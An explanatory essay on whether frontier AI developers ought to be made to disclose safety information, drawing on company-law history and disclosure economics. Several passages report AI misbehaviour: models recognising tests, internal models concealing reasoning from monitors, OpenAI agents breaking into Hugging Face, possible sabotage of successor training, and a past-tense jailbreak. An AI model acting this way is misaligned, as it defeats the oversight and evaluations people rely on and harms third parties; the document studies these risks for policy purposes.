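# Mandatory Safety Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers, and Whether Counterparties Can Inquire for Themselves

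## What does a frontier AI developer know about safety that others do not?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" for models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper says "could" because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. It acknowledges that the definition is too loose for regulation, and suggests the amount of computing used in training as a first proxy.

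Legislators have since used that proxy. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

Frontier AI developers know things about the dangers of their own models that their lenders, their customers and the public do not. This is a large information asymmetry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Much of that stays inside the company. New transparency and incident-reporting laws may narrow the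 gap, but Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge how useful those laws are.

Developers themselves do not know everything that outsiders would like to learn about safety. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result before release may only mean that the model recognised the test. A duty to disclose can share only what developers already know, and it may even discourage them from learning more. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, grant that pressure to publish could make developers less willing to examine their own practices closely.

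### Seven kinds of safety information

How much an outsider can learn depends on the kind of information. In the table, "ordinary access" means the access any paying user has, through either a chat window or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

| Information | Can an outsider observe it? | Can an outsider test for it through ordinary access? | What only the developer can supply |
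|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | No | Partly, on the released model with its safeguards on | Results with safeguards off; results for unreleased models |
| Behaviour seen in training | No | Barely; traces may survive in the finished model | Training records, and problems it found and fixed |
| Safeguards and their failures | Some, when users publicise a bypass | Yes for safeguards that face the user, no for internal monitoring | Known weaknesses; how internal monitoring works |
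| Incidents | Sometimes, by whoever suffers the harm | No | The full count, the causes, the near misses |
| Security of model weights | Only once a theft comes to light | No | Nearly everything |
| Use of unreleased models inside the company | No | No | Everything |
| Who can stop a release | No | No | Who decides, and whether they have ever used the power |

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anyone can try such a test on a released model, but the model's safeguards refuse harmful requests, so a low score may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in building biological weapons. An API user would have struggled to discover that.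 Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which lets outside researchers examine their internals directly.

Customers are better placed to judge a model's ordinary reliability, and can sometimes judge it better than the developer can. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A hospital whose staff read a model's answers all day could catch this kind of fault, which the developer's standard tests might miss.

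Behaviour in training is much harder for outsiders to observe. A developer can watch a model learn to cheat on its tasks or hide its reasoning, and can then train the habit away or believe that it has, while customers see only the finished product. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by the news outlet Axios that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving explanations that mislead human monitors. This evidence is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, as news of this kind usually does unless the company releases it.

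Outsiders test the safeguards that users constantly encounter, and sometimes get past them with very simple methods. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. But outsiders cannot test the monitoring that a developer runs over its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) unless the developer invites them. According to Charnock and colleagues, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was invited to do so and spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, which means that Anthropic had not known about them either.

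An incident leaves traces outside the developer when it affects someone else's systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Even so, OpenAI and other firms have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No one outside the developer witnesses a near miss that stays within its own systems.

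The security of a model's weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Outsiders cannot lawfully test that security by attacking it without the company's permission. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei chose to publish that figure, but outsiders cannot tell whether it covers most of the issues or how many were serious.

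How a developer uses unreleased models internally is the category of information most closed to outsiders, and arguably the most important for what comes next. Bengio and colleagues write that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Charnock and colleagues list questions an outsider would need answered about these systems, such as how long they run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors. An outsider can't answer these questions by buying the public model. The answers matter because a model doing AI research could, if misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or compromised, put exploitable flaws into code or corrupt its successor's training data.

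Developers publish some of their rules for stopping a release in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Many frameworks contain "if-then" commitments to apply stated protections or halt if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. An outsider who reads one still cannot tell who judged that a model fell below the threshold, or whether anyone objected. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

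At present prices, an outsider could hardly afford to build a comparable model to study. According to estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year.

The practical alternative is an agreement with the developer that gives evaluators access paying customers lack. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they get access to model checkpoints (saved copies from stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

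Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold much of this information, since details of a safeguard can help someone evade it and details of training can help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers could address most of these concerns by giving the public summaries and trusted recipients fuller documents. They concede that neither measure would remove the fear of looking bad, which is presumably strongest where the information is most useful.

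### Who wants it, and what for

A counterparty is anyone who contracts with the developer. Counterparties need to know different things, depending on the decision each has to make.

- Investors decide whether to buy or hold shares, and at what price. They now include the general public, since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report. Securities law protects them through materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important.
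- Lenders decide whether to lend, at what interest and on what conditions. They care about a catastrophe, a lawsuit or a forced shutdown that would stop repayment.
- Compute suppliers, which rent out or sell the chips and data centres, decide whether to provide capacity and what conduct to forbid on it.
- Customers decide whether to rely on a model and for which tasks. Some are downstream providers, businesses that build another company's model into their own products and pass its faults on to their users.
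- Insurers decide whether to cover the developer, what to charge and which losses to exclude.

Employees also have contracts with the developer, but many already have information that everyone else on the list is asking for. They decide whether to stay, and whether to raise an alarm internally or with the authorities.

Governments decide what to permit. The stakes of that decision are rising in the United States, where three bills before Congress would create a regulator able to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

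Third parties are people who have no contract with the developer but whom its models may harm, such as a patient whose records are in a hacked database. They too must decide how to protect themselves, whether to sue, and what to ask of their representatives. But they have no purchase or loan to withhold, and most will not learn that they are third parties until after an incident.

### Four routes out of the company

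When publication is voluntary, the developer chooses what to include. Besides safety frameworks, developers mainly publish system cards, also called model cards, which report on one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. In theory, voluntary publication should reveal a lot, because buyers treat silence as bad news and firms therefore choose to disclose. Economists call this result unraveling.

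Private inquiry means getting information by asking, testing or bargaining for it, without a law that compels its release. For example, a bank sends a questionnaire before it lends, a customer runs a trial, or an insurer requires an inspection before issuing a policy. Private inquiry can reveal more than publication, since a recipient who signs a confidentiality agreement can see things that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to post online. It can even reach the most closed category of information. Charnock and colleagues report that METR studied the strongest in-house models of four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. All four companies had agreed to it, though, and any of them could have declined.

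Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to release specified information. When the information must go to the public, everyone gets the same document, including people who would never have known to ask for it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. The statute requires developers to publish frameworks, and to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model.

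Mandatory reporting to a regulator imposes the same kind of duty but narrows the audience. SB 53 also requires this kind of reporting, both for summaries of the risks of internal use and for what it calls "critical safety incidents", serious events such as harmful theft of model weights or loss of control over a model. A confidential report can include details that would help an attacker if they were public. The drawback is that lenders, customers and third parties never read the report, and have to trust that the regulator understood it and acted on it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents the California law as a division of labour in which companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence, because they hold the expertise, and government bodies check the claims.

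Whichever way outsiders get safety information from a developer, the hardest part is verifying it. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside has the access to contradict it, although they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can hurt the company later. Legal power to demand documents doesn't resolve the problem quickly either. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which takes the quotation from another outlet. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with his office. Since even a state with subpoena power can end up in such a dispute, a mid-sized customer should not expect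 to learn more from a questionnaire.

### When private inquiry is enough

Whether private inquiry suffices depends on what information is sought and who is asking. A single yes or no would be misleading, because a downstream provider asking about error rates is in a very different position from a householder asking about stolen weights.

Private inquiry "suffices" for a given party and a given fact if the party can get the answer before it has to decide, and can either check the answer or penalize the developer for a false one. If the danger falls on other people, the party's decision must also take them into account. A lender, for example, might learn everything about a model's capacity for harm and still lend because it expects to be repaid regardless.

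## Why does company law make companies publish information?

Legislators required companies to publish information long before AI, mostly with lenders and suppliers in mind. When a limited company fails, its shareholders lose only what they put in. If it owes its suppliers £1 million and has £200,000 left, the suppliers lose the other £800,000, however rich the shareholders are. In an ordinary partnership, the suppliers could pursue the partners' own houses and savings. Because a limited company's creditors can pursue only the company, the law lets them, and everyone else, look at its finances.

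*Transparency* (2023), a chapter of *Mayson, French & Ryan on Company Law*, calls companies' duty to publish information "a significant price" for limited liability. The German chamber of commerce IHK gives businesses much the same explanation in *Disclosure obligations*. The history is more complicated than this explanation suggests.

### Britain collected the price late

Britain created its public register of companies as a remedy for fraud, before it introduced general limited liability. In the early 1840s William Gladstone chaired a parliamentary committee on company scandals, many of them fraudulent share promotions. IPI Academy traces the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 to that committee's work. The Act created the office of registrar and let a business incorporate by registering, without the expense of its own Act of Parliament. Members were still liable for the company's debts. They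 gained limited liability only in 1855, according to Osborne Clarke's *Great Parliaments of the past* (2015).

Companies registered under the 1844 Act had to file balance sheets, but Parliament dropped that duty in 1856, a year after it granted limited liability. The new Act, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, let seven people form a company by signing a memorandum and left the company to decide whether to publish accounts.

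For the next half-century, a creditor who wanted to see a company's accounts usually had to ask for them. The list of members on the register was a partial substitute. Members had usually paid for only part of their shares, and the company could demand the rest. As the *Mayson, French & Ryan* chapter explains, their ability to pay was an important part of the company's creditworthiness.

Parliament brought back compulsory balance sheets in 1907 but exempted private companies, which could not offer shares to the public. The Company Law Amendment Committee (1926) counted 81,809 private companies out of 90,918, so the exemption covered 90% of companies.

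The Cohen Committee (1945), which reviewed company law for the government, wanted to keep an exemption only for small family businesses, but it found no workable test based on capital, staff or turnover. Parliament instead created the "exempt private company" in 1948, with a definition that depended largely on who owned and controlled the company. By February 1966, nearly 80% of Britain's half a million companies had the exemption, including some of the largest, according to a Commons debate in Hansard (1966), the official record of Parliament. A minister told the Lords that December that the figure was 70%. Parliament abolished the category in the *Companies Act 1967*.

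Most British companies traded on credit for decades without publishing accounts. This is fairly good evidence that private inquiry can work, and it counts against the view that limited liability requires public accounts.

### The Daihatsu dealers

The First Company Law Directive of 1968 set common disclosure rules for the European Community. According to worker-participation.eu, it required limited companies to disclose their constitution, their capital, any winding-up and the names of the people who can sign on their behalf. It also required them to disclose their annual accounts, though this duty did not apply to private limited companies until a further directive in 1978.

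Under the 1968 directive, the sanction for failing to disclose a fact is that the company generally cannot rely on it against an outsider who did not know it. For example, if a company dismisses a director and does not announce it, the company may have to honour a contract he signs the following week.

The duty to publish accounts carried no such built-in sanction, and many companies in Germany ignored it. Daihatsu Deutschland, which imported the Japanese carmaker's vehicles, had published no accounts since 1989. An association of its dealers asked a local court to order publication or impose a fine. The court refused because German law let only a company's members, creditors and works councils (bodies that represent employees) apply for the fine.

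The European Court of Justice decided the case in 1997 as *Verband deutscher Daihatsu-Händler eV v Daihatsu Deutschland GmbH*. Germany argued that the directive protected only members and creditors. The court held that publication is primarily for third parties who do not know or "cannot obtain sufficient knowledge of" the company's finances, and that Germany could not restrict applications for a penalty to its short list of insiders.

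The Daihatsu case is about as direct an answer as company law has to the suggestion that outsiders should simply ask for information. The dealers in the association had their own contracts with Daihatsu, but its accounts had still been out of public view for years.

The ruling did not get the dealers Daihatsu's accounts, because a directive binds member states and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. The judges left open a claim for compensation from the German state. The European Commission had meanwhile brought a case against Germany over the missing penalties, and won in 1998. In The CFO's *German companies have fear of filing* (1997), a KPMG partner predicted that the government would do nothing until a court forced it to. Germany did not enforce the requirement effectively until 2007.

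### Can't creditors look after themselves?

Some counterparties can get information or protect themselves directly, so they have little reason to wait for filings on the public register. A bank that lends to a private company will ask for management accounts, the internal figures that directors use to run the business, often monthly. It can also take security over the company's property and include a right to information in the loan agreement. A supplier worried about being paid can shorten credit from sixty days to thirty, or demand cash on delivery.

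Filed accounts are also old. British private companies have nine months from the end of their financial year to file, down from ten, according to ICAEW's *Specific legislative changes affecting private companies*. Accounts for the year to December 2025 need not appear until the end of September 2026, and they can then remain the latest available for another year. By then the balance sheet is 21 months old, and a company that was healthy at the end of 2025 may be insolvent.

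Publication has disadvantages for the company too. In the Lords debate on the 1967 Act (Hansard, 1966), Viscount Eccles gave the example of a large group with shops in several towns, which would publish one combined turnover figure, while the owner of a single shop next door would have to reveal his own. Another peer suggested that private companies could instead certify their solvency within six months of the year-end. Creditors would then get the conclusion without the figures behind it. An AI developer that certified its model as safe without showing the test results would be doing something similar.

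Eccles nonetheless thought the new duty would help creditors. He declared an interest in Courtaulds, a large textile company and so the kind of creditor that was supposed to be able to look after itself. People said that bank managers judged creditworthiness by asking for accounts, but in his experience the accounts that exempt companies handed over were often "not worth the paper they are written on", and many were unaudited. A business with a vast number of small customers could not investigate them all. A legal duty gives access to a document and sets a minimum standard for it, while a private request may produce whatever the company happens to have.

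Small creditors also can't insist on seeing a company's financial information. A plumber owed £3,000 by a building firm will not get its management accounts, and if he makes them a condition of the next job, the firm can hire another plumber. Even creditors with more leverage benefit from not having to ask, since one filing can replace separate requests from, say, 500 suppliers.

Most suppliers probably never read the filing. They rely on credit reference agencies, which collect information from the register and sell reports. *Sebry v Companies House*, a 2015 case that the *Mayson, French & Ryan* chapter describes, shows how quickly an entry on the register can reach a company's creditors. Companies House, the British registrar, carelessly entered a winding-up order against Taylor and Sons Ltd when the court had made it against Taylor and Son Ltd. The agencies picked up the entry at once.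 The bank withdrew Taylor and Sons' overdraft, suppliers demanded immediate payment, and the long-established company went into administration.

The case shows that counterparties do use a public register, and that a notice of a single event can reach them within days even though annual accounts take months. But nobody in the chain caught the mistake in time. The same chapter describes a man who used forged powers of attorney to register partnerships in the names of Lebanese banks, allegedly so that he could pose as their representative. At the time, the registrar had no general duty to check whether filings were true. Parliament has since given Companies House stronger powers to question what it receives, but for most of the register's history, publication spread false statements as widely as true ones.

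### The small-company compromise

Modern law requires less disclosure from smaller companies. In Britain a company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions for two years running: turnover of £15 million or less, a balance sheet of £7.5 million or less, and 50 employees or fewer, according to Hawsons' *Companies House accounts filing requirements*. A small company files accounts but can leave out the profit and loss account, so a creditor can see what it owned and owed on one day but not whether it was making money.

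The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 was meant to end this. The government planned to make small companies file profit and loss accounts from April 2027, but in July 2025 it delayed the change to consult further (Scott, 2026, *UK Government confirms Companies House accounts and filing reforms will go ahead*). In June 2026 Companies House announced that the duty would start in April 2028. In a large concession, small companies can opt out of having their profit and loss accounts published, though the registrar, the tax authority and law enforcement will still see them.

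The reform began as a requirement to publish, but a small company that opts out therefore only has to report confidentially to the state. This helps the state catch fraud and tax evasion, but is much less useful to the plumber.

### Germany starts enforcing

Germany provides the best natural experiment on compulsory accounts, because companies had a duty to publish them for about twenty years before the state seriously enforced it. *Mandatory Financial Information Disclosure and Credit Ratings* (Vanhaverbeke, Balsmeier and Doherr, 2024) estimates that about 5% of private limited companies complied in that period, while Laschewski and Nasev (2017) estimate about 16% for unlisted firms. A law passed in 2006 introduced recurring fines of €2,500 to €25,000, and compliance rose above 90%. More than a million firms published accounts for the first time.

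Laschewski and Nasev found that the non-compliant firms were smaller and more profitable than the compliant ones and had lower effective tax rates. This doesn't fit well with the assumption that silent companies have bad news to hide. Some of these firms may have been hiding good news from competitors.

Vanhaverbeke and colleagues studied how publication affected credit ratings, using about 260,000 firms and the records of Creditreform, Germany's largest rating agency. They focused on firms that gave the agency full accounts both before and after the change. The agency's analysts therefore had the same kind of information throughout, but after the change everybody else could see it too. The comparison groups included Austrian companies, which already had a duty to publish, and German firms with unlimited liability, which never had one.

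After the reform, roughly one firm in four had its rating lowered by a notch, even though the downgraded firms were less likely to default. The drop came entirely from the analysts' personal judgements. The paper's explanation is that analysts were protecting their reputations. An analyst who gives a good rating based on private information will look foolish if the firm fails and its public accounts had looked weak. Analysts began giving more weight to bad public news and less to good private news.

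Banks seem to have noticed that ratings had become less accurate, since the link between ratings and bank lending weakened by about 29%. The link with suppliers' credit weakened by only 6%, so suppliers, who are less sophisticated creditors, kept trusting the ratings. Still, the average firm received more credit from both banks and suppliers after the reform, so the accounts were probably worth having for creditors as a whole, despite the damage to ratings. AI evaluators who see confidential results alongside a developer's public report could face the same temptation to stick to what everyone can check.

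Exemptions also had side effects. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) found that after enforcement began, the credit agency Creditreform held about 68% more financial statements from firms that had to publish and about 43% fewer from firms that didn't. An agency that can read some firms' accounts for free has less need to seek accounts from similar firms.

The same thing happened around the size threshold. Firms just above it disclosed about 65% more than Breuer and colleagues would have expected under a voluntary system, and firms just below it disclosed about 35% less. Both figures rely on a benchmark built from much larger firms, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than the exact percentage. Still, the pattern suggests that mandatory disclosure by some companies can reduce what outsiders learn about the rest.

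### Delaware asks for much less

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. A private Delaware company publishes no accounts. Its certificate of incorporation is public, and it files a short annual report with its address and its directors' names, but the state does not ask for a balance sheet. Shareholders can inspect certain records if they have a proper purpose. Lenders and suppliers get whatever they negotiate. (A company that sells shares to the public comes under federal securities law, which is a separate matter.)

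American companies that don't publish accounts still borrow enormous sums, so public accounts are evidently not a precondition for credit. Large lenders write their own disclosure rules into their contracts. This is less reassuring for small creditors, who have as little bargaining power in Delaware as anywhere else and no public register of accounts to consult.

Delaware does have one disclosure duty that sounds closer to safety. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose certificates name some benefit to the public that they will pursue. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Section 366 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a statement on how the company has promoted the benefit and those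 people's interests. It must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, on whether the company met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

The company must give this statement to its shareholders at least once every two years, but it does not have to publish it or send it to lenders, customers or the government. A company can choose, in its certificate or bylaws, to report more often, make the statement public or use an outside standard. By default, the board sets the standard and judges its own work against it. Nothing in the list requires the statement to mention a dangerous-capability result or a security breach unless that fact bears on an objective the board chose.

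Two years is also a very long time in AI. A developer could train, release and retire several models between statements.

People affected by the company's conduct have no right to receive the statement, even though it covers their interests. They also cannot sue if the board neglects those interests. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

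### Solvency is not safety

A developer could comply with all of these laws and reveal nothing about whether its models are dangerous. Counterparties ordinarily worry about whether a company will pay and whether a deal will bind it. The company's accounts help them judge the first by showing what it owns, owes and earns, and its list of directors helps with the second by showing who can sign a contract.

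Larger British companies must also describe the principal risks they face, but only risks *to the company*. The chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital belongs in that description only to the extent that it could cost the developer money, through lawsuits or lost customers, so the harm to patients counts only indirectly. Patients who win damages may become creditors of a sort, but they had no chance to ask for accounts or shorten credit beforehand.

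Politicians have sometimes wanted company disclosure to do more than protect creditors. Hansard (1967) records a minister defending the new filing duty as a service to employees and the public as well as creditors, and calling publicity "one great safeguard against abuse". A British White Paper went further in 1973, according to The Lipton Archive's *English Company Law Reform Proposals* (1973). It treated openness as the first principle in securing responsible behaviour, and put the burden of proof on those who defend secrecy. That reasoning would also cover a dangerous AI model, but the documents companies had to file remained mostly financial. The EU's newer sustainability rules require large companies to report their effects on people and the environment, but they are an addition to the old bargain and contain little about AI models.

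The size exemptions also suit safety badly. Asking less of a small company makes sense if the concern is unpaid debts, because a small company can usually run up only small ones. But the harm a model could do isn't tied to its developer's revenue in this way. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers above a revenue threshold, though a company well below it could still train a model as dangerous as those of its larger rivals.

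## Would a developer disclose bad news without being made to?

A legal duty to publish achieves little if companies would publish anyway. The theory of unraveling predicts that they would, even when the news is bad. It was a response to a more pessimistic argument about used cars.

### Lemons

The gloomier argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A "lemon" is slang for a bad car. Owners learn over time whether they have one, but buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

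Akerlof gives a numerical example in which the whole market disappears. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of 0.5. It is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. At any other price, the average car on sale is also worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys a car.

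If customers can't see how safe frontier models are, developers are unlikely to leave the market, but they may put less effort into safety. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, the reward for one seller's quality goes mainly to the group. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards its customers can't observe improves the reputation of all AI models, including its rivals', and can charge hardly any more for its own.

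### How silence unravels

Akerlof's car owners cannot prove their cars are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what happens when sellers can prove their claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached essentially the same answer.

In Grossman's example, a seller has a box containing between 0 and 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and can reveal as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

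The same reasoning applies to AI developers who have tested their models. In an invented example, five developers have models worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer once the buyer takes safety into account. Each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five values but not which developer has which, so at first they value a silent developer's model at the average, 50.

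| What buyers pay a silent developer | Developer that now discloses | Average of those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The one worth 100 | 37.5 |
| 37.5 | The one worth 75 | 25 |
| 25 | The one worth 50 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | The one worth 25 | 0 |

The developer worth 75 would already gain by disclosing in the first row, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if developers disclose one at a time. By the end, only the worst developer is silent, so buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Real buyers don't need to go through the rounds, since they can work out the result in advance. Milgrom calls their attitude "extreme skepticism".

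Grossman shows that the result holds even if the seller is a monopolist and its buyers have never dealt with it before and never will again. He thought this mattered most for new products, which buyers know little about and which often have only one seller. Frontier AI is close to this case, since it has few sellers and new models come out every few months.

If unraveling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, because developers would already publish whatever a disclosure law would require. Something like this probably does happen with ordinary performance. Developers know that customers would be suspicious of a coding model launched without any coding scores.

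But the argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers know the developer has the information, that they can check what it tells them, and that they draw the right conclusion when it tells them nothing. These are strong assumptions, and each can fail for safety information.

### Disclosure can be expensive

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added a cost to publishing, such as the advantage competitors gain from what a company publishes. Suppose that disclosure costs each of the five developers 30. The developer worth 100 keeps 70 after disclosing, which is more than the 50 it would get by staying silent, so it discloses. The average of the others is then 37.5, and the developer worth 75 keeps 45 after disclosing, so it discloses too. The remaining three have an average of 25. The one worth 50 would keep only 20 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and the unraveling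 stops.

Buyers can't tell a mediocre model from a dangerous one, so they now pay 25 for each of the three silent developers' models. That is too much for the worst model and too little for the best.

More suspicious buyers can get more information out of the same developers. If buyers had valued silence at 12.5 from the start, the developer worth 50 would have disclosed, because keeping 20 is better than getting 12.5. Only the developers worth 0 and 25 would then be silent, and buyers' low opinion of them would be correct.

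In Verrecchia's model, silence is not always a sign of bad news. This fits the evidence from Germany, where companies that ignored their duty to publish accounts were more profitable on average than those that complied. A developer may likewise withhold a respectable safety result because the details would help a competitor or a future plaintiff.

Some of what a developer loses by disclosing bad news is not a loss to society. If a rival reads about a failed safeguard and repairs its own, the developer loses an advantage, but the rival's users are safer. Suppose that 20 of the 30 in the example is a loss of this kind, and that rivals gain the same 20. Society then loses only 10 from disclosure, but the developer considers its own loss of 30 and stays silent too often. This is a good argument for making developers disclose, but it doesn't apply to details that help an attacker get past a safeguard,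 because disclosing those harms everyone else.

### "We never ran that test"

A silent developer may have nothing to report. Milgrom rules this out by assuming that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He calls the assumption extreme and suggests relaxing it, but doesn't do so himself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, worked out what happens when buyers can't tell whether a company has any information.

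Suppose five of ten developers ran the test and found their models to be worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The other five never ran it, and their models are worth 50 on average. If the developers with models worth 0 and 25 say nothing, they join the five that didn't test in a silent group of seven. The group's models are worth 275 in total, so buyers value a silent developer's model at about 39.

A tested developer whose model is worth 50 discloses, since it would get only 39 by staying silent. Developers whose models are worth 0 and 25 do better by hiding their results, and nothing forces them to disclose, because buyers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result at all. This hurts untested developers, who get only 39 for models worth 50 on average. They would find it very hard to prove that they never ran the test.

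For many dangerous-capability tests, a developer can stay silent about a bad result without raising much suspicion, because outsiders can't see whether it ran the test. If a particular test became standard practice, or if the law required it, outsiders would expect every large developer to have a result. Silence would then look bad, and developers might publish the result without a separate duty to do so.

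A developer also has a perverse incentive not to test, so that it never learns of a bad result. This incentive is weaker when disclosure is voluntary, because a developer that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. In the example, the developer has a strong reason to test, since it can expect about 61 on average if it tests and 39 if it never does.

Suppose the law makes developers publish every test result but doesn't make them test. A developer that tests will get 50 on average, because it can no longer hide bad results. A developer that doesn't test also gets 50, because buyers know it isn't hiding a result. If the test costs even a small amount, it's not worth running. A developer that already suspects a bad result has even more reason to avoid testing, at least until buyers become suspicious of developers that don't test. Legislators who want to know about a danger therefore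 have to require the test as well as the publication.

The threat of litigation can discourage a developer from studying hazards even without a disclosure law. A developer that finds a hazard and keeps quiet may have to hand over the test results in court years later, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody studies a hazard the company has no plan to fix.

### Claims that buyers can't check

Grossman contrasts a claim that is easy to check, a seller's statement that a box holds ten oranges, with one that is nearly impossible to check, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim. A customer can't check a precise score on a dangerous-capability test either, though it sounds more like the seller's claim, because the developer ran the test with the model's safeguards off and the released model has them on.

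If developers can lie without risk, one whose model is worth 0 will publish the same report as one whose model is worth 100. Buyers will then learn nothing from the reports and pay 50 for every model, which brings back Akerlof's problem. A law against fraud helps only if someone eventually discovers the truth.

Grossman's remedy is a warranty. Even if buyers can't verify quality, they can often see when a product fails, and the seller can promise to pay them if it does. Suppose a clinic buys an AI booking system that is worth $100,000 a year when it works and $20,000 when it fails (these figures are invented too). With a warranty that pays $80,000 for a failure, the clinic gets $100,000 in value whether or not the system works, so it doesn't need to know how reliable the system is. A developer would expect to pay out $1,600 a year if its system has a 2% chance of failing, and $24,000 if the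 chance is 30%. Grossman argues that if a developer refuses to cover the full loss, buyers should conclude that it is trying to mislead them.

Developers could offer warranties of this kind for outages or some kinds of error. For a catastrophe they are almost useless, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns and much of it would fall on people who never bought the warranty. How customers use a model also affects how often it fails. Grossman leaves this out of his main economic model, although he thinks his result holds in some cases where buyers can affect the risk.

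Even when every statement is true and easy to check, a developer can choose which ones to make. Milgrom considers a buyer who can only take in a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes everything else is no better than the worst fact he has heard. A developer might run 40 safety tests and describe five of them to a busy customer, with scores of 92, 90, 88, 87 and 85. The customer can infer that the other 35 scores are 85 or lower, but he can't tell whether the lowest is 84 or 10, and the test with the lowest score is the most likely to reveal a safety problem.

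### Do people really read silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. In each round, one player, the sender, received a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher.

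According to the theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. A receiver who learned nothing from silence would guess 3, the average.

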